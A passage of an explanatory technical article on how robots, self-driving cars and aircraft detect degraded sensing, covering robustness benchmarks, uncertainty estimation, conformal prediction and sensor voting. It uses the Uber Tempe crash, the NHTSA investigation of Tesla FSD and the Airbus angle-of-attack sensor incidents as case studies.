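| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Noise or blur in the image | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |

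Moving the camera acts like sensor bias. If a camera 1 metre from the table turns by 5 degrees, everything in its image shifts by the equivalent of about 9 centimetres at the table, and a robot that learned to reach for a particular place in the image will miss. The wrist camera avoids much of this error because it moves with the arm. Some of the changes were large, up to double the distance or 75 degrees around the scene, so a small knock to the camera would presumably have a smaller effect.

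Fei and colleagues also found direct evidence that the models had memorised positions. Extra objects on the table barely affected several models, but success fell sharply when the researchers moved the object the robot was supposed to pick up. When they changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, the robot tended to carry out the original task, and success dropped almost to zero. Combining two changes reduced success by more than their separate effects would predict, so testing one disturbance at a time overstates how well the models cope with disturbances.

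Further training on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations, generated under varied conditions, raised one model's success rate from 67.9% to 79.5% across the full benchmark of 10,030 disturbed tasks. The rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% on tasks with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% on tasks with a changed starting pose. The same process generated the training and test conditions, so the gain may be smaller for kinds of disturbance that the designers did not anticipate.

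Newer models do better overall but still have weak points. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8% on the same benchmark, with 96.2% for changed starting poses but 60.9% for changed camera positions. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded in 96.75% of the standard tasks and, with no extra training, in 80.03% of the disturbed ones. A model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranked fourth of fourteen on the benchmark but succeeded only 9.8% of the time when the camera moved. An average over many disturbances can therefore hide one that makes the robot fail almost every task.

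Smaller tests on real robots had similar results. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026), a robot arm succeeded every time with clean images, in 3 of 40 trials with blurred images, and in none of 40 in a dim room with added image noise. Software that repaired each image before passing it to the robot's model raised the number of successes to 35 with blurred images and 33 in the dim, noisy condition. The software had no extra view of the scene, so most of the failures came from the model's dependence on clean images.

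Tasks that require precise movement remain difficult. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a robot with a camera in a position not used in training. After training with several other camera positions, the robot completed a task with a headphone stand in 5 of 30 attempts. Adding a method that trains the model to choose the same movement from different viewpoints raised this to 14. With this method, the robot also succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid, which is larger and requires less exact alignment.

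### Errors without a known distribution

Classical filtering relies on engineers being able to summarise the noise in a few numbers. Khan and colleagues point out, however, that nobody can fully know beforehand how learned components will behave. *StableVLA* (2026) illustrates the difference by adding ordinary random noise to a robot's camera images at increasing strengths and recording the robot's success on four groups of tasks.

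| Tasks | Clean | Strength 3 | Strength 4 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different objects | 96.0% | 96.6% | 93.0% | 83.0% |
| Different goals | 97.2% | 90.6% | 67.8% | 41.8% |
| Different positions | 72.2% | 71.4% | 50.6% | 9.4% |
| Long tasks | 93.2% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 3.4% |

Although the noise in the images has a simple, known distribution, its effect on the robot does not follow one. The strongest noise lowers the success rate by 13 percentage points on one group of tasks and by 90 on another. Stronger image corruption does not always make results worse. With a blur that imitates a zooming lens, success on the first group fell from 48.0% to 5.8% between strengths 3 and 4, then rose to 18.0% at strength 5. Similarly, *Differences in Detection* (2026) reports that noise made an object detector designed for robustness worse overall, but the detector also found some objects it had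 missed in the clean images.

Engineers cannot set a safety margin for a learned detector the way they would for a radar, by measuring the noise and allowing for three standard deviations. They also cannot assume that a detector that works in light and heavy fog will work in moderate fog. They often pass a detector's output to a Kalman filter that tracks each object. The filter assumes that errors are independent from one image to the next, but the detector's errors may not be.

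### Errors that last

Whether a detector's errors are independent from one image to the next makes an enormous difference. Suppose a detector processes 10 images a second and misses a visible obstacle in 0.1% of them, or 36 times an hour. If these misses were independent, software could keep tracking the obstacle until the detector had missed it three times in a row, which would happen by chance about once in 28,000 hours.

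Real errors cluster because successive frames show nearly the same scene through the same dirty lens. If the 36 mistakes came one after another, the detector would miss the obstacle for 3.6 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 108 metres. The error rate is 0.1% whether the mistakes are scattered or consecutive, so this average alone cannot distinguish a detector that makes brief, harmless errors from one that fails for several seconds on one unusual object.

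Some newer tests include disturbances that begin partway through a robot's task and persist. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) starts the disturbance at a random point and keeps it there until the task ends, in 200 trials for each of five kinds of disturbance. A robot can also prolong its own errors. One wrong movement may put the arm in a pose that training did not cover, and Fei and colleagues found that unfamiliar poses were among the hardest conditions. This may partly explain why noise does much more harm in long tasks.

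### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV, had an experimental automated driving system and a human operator in the driver's seat. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the road was dry and had street lighting. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system reported no sensor failures.

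The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away and the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). From that speed, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in 28 metres. But the software, which had to sort each object into a category, kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
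| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

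Self-driving cars normally use machine-learned classifiers, which have difficulty with a person walking beside a bicycle. The wrong labels alone need not have been fatal, because the sensors kept registering the woman's position. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving steadily across the road. It treated an unknown object as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle twice in a row, it assumed that she would travel along her lane like other traffic. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

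At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around what it treated as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, the pedestrian had moved too far for that, and the software registered an emergency but did not respond for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During the delay, either the system was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the operator. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, which it did 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

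The design thus relied on the operator to notice an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car showed that she spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she had put the phone, including from 6 seconds to 1 second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In a reconstruction under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car slowly towards the site could see a person with a bicycle from 194 metres away.

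The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It also rarely checked recordings from inside the cars, although its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules.

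Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

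After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking active, removed the one-second delay, and put a second person back in each car. The revised software keeps an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and it allows for pedestrians who cross anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The engineers already knew which case the software had to handle, so the result is weaker evidence that it would handle other unusual objects.

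## Can a system tell when its own sensing has failed?

The software in Uber's test car repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian, but this did not trigger an alert to the operator. A system can alert its operator to a sensing failure only if it can detect the failure. The function that detects when a system's own sensing has become too poor to rely on is called degradation detection. Engineers build it in several ways, and each misses certain faults.

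### Comparing readings with a prediction

A Kalman filter predicts every reading before it arrives, so a simple fault check is to compare the reading with the prediction. For the wandering cart described earlier, the prediction has an error variance of 1.62 square metres and the sensor's noise adds 1. The difference between reading and prediction should therefore have a variance of 2.62 square metres, or a typical size of 1.62 metres.

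1. Subtract the predicted reading from the actual one.
2. Divide the difference by its expected size, 1.62 metres.
3. Raise an alarm if the result is larger than 3 in either direction, which means a difference of more than 4.85 metres.

A healthy sensor triggers this alarm about once in 370 readings. A fault that shifts a reading by 10 metres triggers it almost every time. Engineers can also average the squared differences over a few dozen readings to detect growing noise. If water on the sensor raised its noise variance from 1 to 4, the average would rise from 2.62 to about 7.

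A steady bias is much harder to catch. Suppose the cart's sensor suddenly reads 3 metres too long. The first biased reading differs from the prediction by an extra 3 metres, which triggers the alarm only about 13% of the time. The filter then moves its estimate towards the biased reading, so the extra difference shrinks to 1.1 metres at the second reading and 0.4 metres at the third. Within a few readings the filter has absorbed the bias, and the check no longer detects it. A bias that grows slowly may never trigger the alarm.

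The check also cannot distinguish a broken sensor from a real but unexpected event. When the car ahead brakes hard, its measured distance differs from the prediction too, and a controller that discarded the reading as faulty would fail to respond to the braking.

### Uncertainty estimates from neural networks

A neural network normally gives an answer without a prediction to compare it with, so engineers train it to estimate its own uncertainty. For aleatoric uncertainty, the part that more training data would not remove, they give the network two outputs: an estimate $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. During training, they penalise each example by

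$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. A larger variance reduces the penalty for an error but increases the second term. The penalty is lowest on average when $\sigma^2$ equals the typical squared error for inputs of that kind, so the network learns to report a large variance for dark or blurred images if the training data included them.

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, the part due to gaps in the model's knowledge, engineers often use an ensemble, a group of networks that they train separately from different random starting points. The networks usually agree on familiar inputs, because the training data determined the answer. On unfamiliar inputs they often disagree. Suppose five networks estimate the distance to a pedestrian:

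| Image | Five estimates (m) | Average (m) | Spread (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 20.1, 19.8, 20.0, 20.3, 19.8 | 20.0 | 0.2 |
| Snow | 14, 22, 19, 27, 18 | 20.0 | 4.3 |

The averages are the same, but the estimates in snow are much less trustworthy. Engineers calculate the total variance by adding the average variance the networks output to the variance between their estimates. If every network outputs a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the total standard deviation is 0.5 metres on the clear day and 4.4 metres in snow.

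An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computing power of one, which is a problem for a robot that has to react quickly. Another method trains only one network, runs it several times on each input with different random parts switched off, and compares the results. This saves training and memory, but the repeated runs still take time. Neither method detects errors learned from the training data. If labellers marked all children on scooters as cyclists, the five networks will agree on the wrong answer.

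Valdenegro-Toro uses a model that learned a wave-shaped curve from one stretch of data to illustrate how such estimates should behave. Outside that stretch, the model's predictions are wrong, but its reported uncertainty grows, which warns the user. He adds that most machine-learning models in practical use cannot give such a warning.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to check whether an input resembles the training data, regardless of the model's answer. Engineers choose a score for unfamiliarity, such as the distance between a new image and the nearest training images, measured in the features that the network extracts. They calculate this score for images that resemble the training data but were not part of it, and set a threshold that, for example, 95% of them fall below. The system gives a warning when a new image scores above the threshold.

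At ten images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means a warning every two seconds on average. A stricter limit on false alarms lets more unfamiliar images through. The uncertainty scores for familiar and unfamiliar images also overlap. Valdenegro-Toro shows this with a network trained to read handwritten digits and then given pictures of clothing. Its uncertainty was very low for some of the clothes and high for some genuine digits.

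Part of this problem has no technical solution. Suppose 30% of the images taken through a slightly fogged lens are indistinguishable from clean ones. Any detector that accepts 95% of clean images must also accept 95% of these, so it misses at least 28.5% of the fogged images.

Engineers also have to build the detector before they know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. A new condition could produce only inputs that the detector accepts as familiar, and the detector would then miss all of them. Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no learning method can reliably detect unfamiliar inputs in every setting, although reliable detection is possible in some restricted settings, for example where familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap.

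Whether an input is familiar also does not determine whether the reading is correct. A detector may correctly find a pedestrian in an unusual image, while a radar that always reads 3 metres short produces ordinary readings that no familiarity test will reject.

### Calibrated confidence

To decide when to ask for help, a machine needs a confidence figure that means something. Confidence is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that of 1,000 answers given with 90% confidence, about 900 are right. Neural networks are often overconfident. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which raises each probability $p_k$ to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

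$$p_k(T)=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_h p_h^{1/T}}$$

Engineers choose the temperature $T$ that best fits a set of labelled examples kept out of training. *Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection and Safety-Gated Recognition for Autonomous Sensing Agents* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a temperature of 1.45 for software that identifies warehouse workers' activities from motion sensors on their bodies. With only two possible activities, this would reduce a confidence of 90% to 82%. The order of the answers stays the same. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which the method cut the average gap between an image classifier's confidence and its accuracy from 12.67% to 0.96%.

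A classifier that is well calibrated on clean data often becomes miscalibrated under distribution shift. For example, the dog-and-cat classifier that relied on fur texture could still assign 99% confidence to its labels on blurred photographs while getting half of them wrong.

Even a perfectly calibrated program can fail to show which objects a person should look at. If 70% of the objects on a road are plastic bags, a program that always answers "bag, 70%" is calibrated, but its confidence is the same for every object.

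### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. For a classifier with a 90% target, the set contains the correct class at least 90% of the time on average.

1. Collect $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. For each one, calculate a score: 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
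3. Sort the scores and find the one at position $(n+1)\times 0.9$, rounded up. Call it $\hat q$.
4. For a new input, include every answer whose probability is at least $1-\hat q$.

If $\hat q$ is 0.8, every answer with at least 20% probability goes into the set. A clear image with 95% for "pedestrian" gives a set of one answer. A poor image with 50% for "pedestrian", 35% for "cyclist" and 15% for "post" gives a set of two. In the warehouse study, $\hat q$ was 0.933, so the set included every activity with a probability of 6.7% or more. A threshold this low means the classifier often gave the correct activity a low probability.

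The guarantee is

$$P(Y\in\Gamma(X))\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $X$ is the new input, $Y$ its correct answer, $\Gamma(X)$ the set and $\alpha$ the accepted share of failures, here 10%. The proof is short. Take 99 calibration examples and one new one. If nothing distinguishes the new example from the others, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, which is exactly when the set contains the right answer. The argument doesn't require a good classifier or noise with a known distribution. A poor classifier just produces larger sets.

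The formal guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally probable. Consecutive video frames violate this condition because they resemble one another, and so does data from a car that was calibrated in summer and then drives into snow. The calibration data must also be separate from any data used to tune the classifier. Guo and colleagues used recordings of the same two people to set both the temperature and $\hat q$, and they acknowledge that this loses the formal guarantee.

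The 90% is also an average over all inputs. Suppose 95% of a car's images are clear and 5% are foggy. If the sets contain the right answer for 94% of clear images but only 14% of foggy ones, the average is still 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the sets usually miss the right answer in fog. Engineers can calibrate separately for fog if they have enough foggy examples and the car can detect fog. But Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that, without further assumptions, a method that guaranteed 90% for every individual input would have to produce sets too large to be useful.

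### Handing over the uncertain cases

If a system can abstain, it answers when its confidence is high and passes the other cases to a person. Suppose a calibrated classifier handles 1,000 cases: 600 with 99% confidence, 250 with 90%, 100 with 75% and 50 with 50%. If it answered them all, it would make 81 errors on average.

| Cases handed over | Cases the machine answers | Errors among them | Error rate |
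|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 81 | 8.1% |
| 50 | 950 | 56 | 5.9% |
| 150 | 850 | 31 | 3.6% |
| 400 | 600 | 6 | 1.0% |

Handing over the first 50 cases removes 25 errors, one for every two cases. Handing over the last 250 also removes 25, one for every ten, so the person spends most of the time on answers that were already right. If a handover is $h$ times as bad as an error, the machine should hand over every case in which its probability of error is greater than $h$. That means the 50 least certain cases when $h=0.3$ and the 150 least certain when $h=0.2$.

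All of this depends on the reported confidence being accurate. Suppose fog lowers the accuracy of 200 of the 600 most confident cases to 70% but leaves their reported confidence at 99%. The machine still keeps these cases, so it makes 64 errors instead of 6. Even after handing over 400 cases, its error rate would be 10.7%, higher than the original system's rate without any handovers.

Guo and colleagues tested a system with a third option, requesting one sensor's data again. They set the penalty for an error at 1, a handover at 0.30 and a sensor request at 0.10, and the software chose the action with the lowest expected penalty. They damaged the recordings in seven ways, such as removing a sensor or adding noise. The error rate among answers the system accepted without help fell from 33.0% to 13.8%. A policy that took each action equally often but chose the cases at random had a higher expected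 penalty, so the gain came from picking the right cases.

However, the researchers gave the software a quality figure for each sensor, such as 0 for a missing one and 0.90 for moderate noise, so the test left out the hardest part of the problem, which is discovering the damage. They also used the same kinds of damage to develop the policy and to test it. An error rate of 13.8% would still be far too high for many safety-critical tasks.

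### Robots that ask for help

KnowNo, which researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind published in 2023, applied conformal prediction to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability. The robot keeps the actions with probabilities above the conformal threshold. It acts if only one remains and asks the person to choose if several do.

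Designers can set a target, such as completing 85% of tasks correctly, and the method meets it on average if new tasks resemble the calibration tasks and people answer the robot's questions correctly. But KnowNo dealt mainly with ambiguous instructions and assumed that the robot had identified the objects on the counter correctly. The robot could therefore act without asking if it misidentified metal as plastic because of a camera error.

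More recent work makes the handover depend on perception itself. In *SPIRIT*, Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026) built a robot arm that hangs from a flying platform and works on industrial pipes and valves. A remote operator controls the robot by moving a second arm, which transmits forces back to the operator's hand. The robot's software locates the valve by matching 3D sensor data to a digital model of the site, then adds forces that guide the arm towards it.

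A statistical method called a Gaussian process compares the new sensor data with the training data to estimate how uncertain the match is. While the uncertainty is low, the operator and the software each contribute half of the force on the arm. When the uncertainty rises above the highest level seen in normal operation, the software's guiding forces switch off and the operator has full control. The display shows the current uncertainty, and the operator can also change the division of control with a foot pedal.

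Fifteen people with little or no remote-control experience used the system to grasp a valve they could not see directly. In some trials, the researchers made the system's perception fail.

| System | Perception | Completed the task | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control with a video screen | Not used | 13 of 15 | 160 |
| Remote control with force feedback and 3D display | Not used | 14 of 15 | 149 |
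| SPIRIT | Working | 15 of 15 | 62 |
| Guiding forces without an uncertainty check | Failing | 6 of 15 | 335 |
| SPIRIT | Failing | 15 of 15 | 78 |

The guiding forces more than halved the time when perception worked, and the uncertainty check kept them from doing harm when perception failed. Lee and colleagues suspect that even 6 out of 15 is too favourable to the system without the check. To protect the hardware, they simulated a failure by shaking the guidance back and forth by 10 centimetres, but a real failure might have driven the arm into a pipe.

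Even with fifteen successes in fifteen attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 18%. The sensor failures were easy to detect because the researchers added noise well beyond what such sensors normally produce. The study did not test a small, steady error in the valve's position, and it left real outdoor failures to future work. SPIRIT works only for tasks that a person can complete by remote control. The arm's operator was already holding the controls, unlike a driver who has stopped paying attention.

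### Tesla's degradation detection

A large US investigation concerns this kind of self-monitoring on public roads. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but requires the driver to watch the road continuously. When Tesla began switching to cameras alone in mid-2021, a choice that remains disputed, it introduced software to detect when visibility had become too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

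On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was involved in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the system's degradation detection the next day. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility and lists about 2.4 million vehicles.

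By March 2026 the regulator had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. It had also narrowed the suspected defect to the system's failure to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

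Tesla judged that its updated detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, so there may have been more.

On 18 March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and added six more recent incidents for review. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, a Reuters report, explains that NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall.

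The crashes do not show how often the detection works, because nobody outside Tesla can compare them with the number of times that FSD encountered fog or glare and warned the driver in time. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for much of the missing information in 24 requests. It asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how much later it alerts the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise. It also asks for counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses, and for the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust.

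In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. A softer alert is less of a nuisance when false alarms are common, which may have been a reason for the change, but a driver who is not looking at the screen can easily miss a silent one. NHTSA has also asked about changes that Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they increased the number of misses.

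Tesla says drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. This implies that drivers should notice fog or glare without an alert. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD does not make the car autonomous. In April 2025, the company announced that it had developed "direct photon-counting", a way of processing camera data that eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have it.

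NHTSA writes that the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to act. In its letter, the regulator lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each one overstates what the system can do. They include a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions".

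Much of Tesla's evidence is not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for one entire set of answers. Answers to the July 2026 questions were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of them, including those on the nine crashes and on unnecessary braking. The answer about the softened alert was still due on 12 August. The investigation appears to remain open, with no recall so far.

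## Do more sensors solve the problem?

A car that relies only on cameras can detect that fog has made them unreliable only from the cameras' own images. Adding a radar provides a separate measurement to compare with those images. Combining the two sensors' readings into one estimate, which engineers call sensor fusion, can also improve accuracy while both sensors work. How much sensor fusion helps depends largely on whether the sensors' errors are independent.

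### Weighting by inverse variance

Say a radar measures the gap to the car ahead as 50 metres with a typical error of 1 metre, and a stereo camera measures it as 55 metres with a typical error of 2 metres. The best weighted average gives each reading a weight in proportion to the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat d=\frac{z_1/\sigma_1^2+z_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat d)=\frac{1}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}$$

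Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the readings and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their typical errors. The radar gets 80% of the weight and the camera 20%, so the estimate is 51 metres. Its typical error is 0.89 metres, slightly less than the radar's. A plain average would give 52.5 metres with a typical error of 1.12 metres, which is worse than using the radar alone.

The gain is much larger when each sensor is good at something different. Radar measures distance well but direction poorly, and a camera does the reverse. With plausible figures for a pedestrian 50 metres away:

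| Sensor | Typical error in distance (m) | Typical error sideways (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Camera | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The radar alone could not identify which lane the pedestrian was in, and the camera could not measure distance accurately enough by itself to determine whether the car had 45 metres to stop or 55.

The weights are only as accurate as the variances used to calculate them. If water on the radar in the first example raised its typical error from 1 metre to 4 and the software kept the old weights, the combined estimate would have a typical error of 3.2 metres. The software would still report a typical error of 0.89 metres, although the combined estimate would be less accurate than the camera alone.

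### Errors that sensors share

The formula above assumes independent errors. If $n$ equally good sensors have errors with a correlation of $r$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

As $n$ grows, the second term disappears but the first does not, so the variance never falls below $r$ times that of a single sensor. For sensors with a typical error of 1 metre:

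| Sensors | Typical error if independent (m) | Typical error if $r=0.2$ (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.45 |

When sensor errors have a correlation of only 0.2, averaging readings from a hundred sensors is no more accurate than averaging readings from five sensors with independent errors. Averaging cannot remove the error the sensors share, just as it cannot remove bias.

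Sensors share errors when they have the same design, calibration standard or power supply, or operate in the same weather. Using different types of sensor removes some of these links but not all. In the British outdoor test, the same downpour weakened the radar and lidar echoes and blurred the camera images. Errors that are nearly independent on a dry day can therefore become correlated in a storm, when the car most needs one sensor to check another.

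### Voting

Averaging works badly when one sensor has failed outright. If three sensors read 4.0, 4.3 and 25.0 degrees, the average of 11.1 is far from all of them. Safety-critical systems often vote instead, and may take the middle value, here 4.3, or reject a reading that differs too much from the rest. A system with only two sensors can detect a disagreement but needs a third to identify which sensor is probably wrong.

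The benefit looks enormous on paper. If each of three sensors fails independently once in 1,000 uses, at least two fail together with a probability of about

$$3\times 0.001^2 = 0.000003$$

or 3 in a million. But some failures have a common cause, a single event that makes several sensors wrong at the same time. If 5% of each sensor's failures are of this kind and affect every sensor, common causes alone defeat the vote $0.05\times0.001$ of the time, or 50 times in a million.

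| Arrangement | Wrong majorities per million uses, all failures independent | With 5% common-cause failures |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Three sensors | 3 | 53 |
| Five sensors | 0.01 | 50 |

Voting still makes the system about 19 times as reliable as a single sensor. But the fourth and fifth sensors add almost no reliability, so engineers gain more from removing common causes of failure. They also need evidence for the 5% figure, which is hard to collect because such failures are rare.

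On Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, all three airspeed indications failed at once and the autopilot disconnected. As Surfing Complexity recounts, investigators believe that ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that they had lost valid data. Such a failure is harder for a voting system to detect when the failed sensors agree on a believable value.

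### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 left Perpignan in southern France with seven people aboard. XL Airways Germany was about to return the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand, and the crew had to check its systems first. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, a summary from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), describes how the crew lost control during one of these checks.

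The A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on the fuselage that turn with the airflow. They measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall, meaning they lose much of their lift. In normal operation the flight computers prevent this by limiting the angle, even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. David and Sartorius (2011), two BEA investigators, explain in *Hands across the sea* that water inside two of the sensors froze at cruising altitude. Both sensors stuck at about 4 degrees, a normal angle for cruising. The monitoring software gave no warning because the two sensors had stuck at almost the same time and their readings still matched.

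Near the end of the flight, the crew improvised a check of the stall protection at about 4,000 feet (1,200 metres). Airbus's manual specifies 14,000 feet, according to the BEA findings reproduced in Albright's case study for pilots. The captain let the aircraft slow down and waited for the computers to intervene, but they never did, because the frozen sensors kept indicating a small angle of attack while the real one grew. The same error distorted the minimum speeds on the pilots' displays.

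The third sensor still worked and triggered a stall warning at 99 knots (183 km/h). The captain applied full power. By then the automatic trim had moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to its full nose-up position. The flight computers soon switched to a mode without automatic trim. Flight Safety Foundation notes that the displays showed an instruction to trim by hand, but nobody did. The nose rose to 57 degrees, and the aircraft hit the sea 62 seconds after the first warning, killing everyone on board. The BEA attributed the accident to the crew's loss of control during the improvised check, in which the blocked sensors kept the protection from working.

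The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, describes how the A321, a longer version of the same aircraft, handles disagreement between sensors. Its computers compare each sensor with the average of all three and reject one that deviates too far. While sensors 1 and 2 remain accepted, the protection uses only those two. Two sensors frozen at the same value can therefore keep the protection from using a correct third sensor, which fits what the BEA found on flight 888T.

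The BFU was investigating an incident in which the same kind of failure had the opposite effect. On 5 November 2014, sensors 1 and 2 of an A321 with 109 people on board froze during the climb out of Bilbao in Spain. The angle that activates the protection becomes smaller as the aircraft flies faster, and it eventually fell below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was in no danger of stalling. It descended at up to 4,000 feet (1,200 metres) a minute before the commander stopped the descent by pulling the stick fully back.

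The voting logic then rejected sensor 3, the only correct one, and a fault message also identified it as faulty. The crew switched off the unit that processed sensor 3's data, which changed nothing. Technicians on the ground looked at all three values and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. Almost an hour after the descent began, the crew switched off unit 2. The computers then had too little accepted data to run the protection, so it shut down and the aircraft flew normally again. The following month, the European regulator required pilots in this situation to switch off two of the three units, deliberately giving up the protection.

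### The Boeing 737 MAX

The automation on Flight 888T relied too heavily on agreement between two sensors. The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a function called MCAS did not compare them before automatically moving the stabiliser to lower the nose. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines sit further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changes how it handles at high angles of attack. According to FAA (2020), a review by the American aviation regulator, a wrong reading from a single sensor could activate MCAS.

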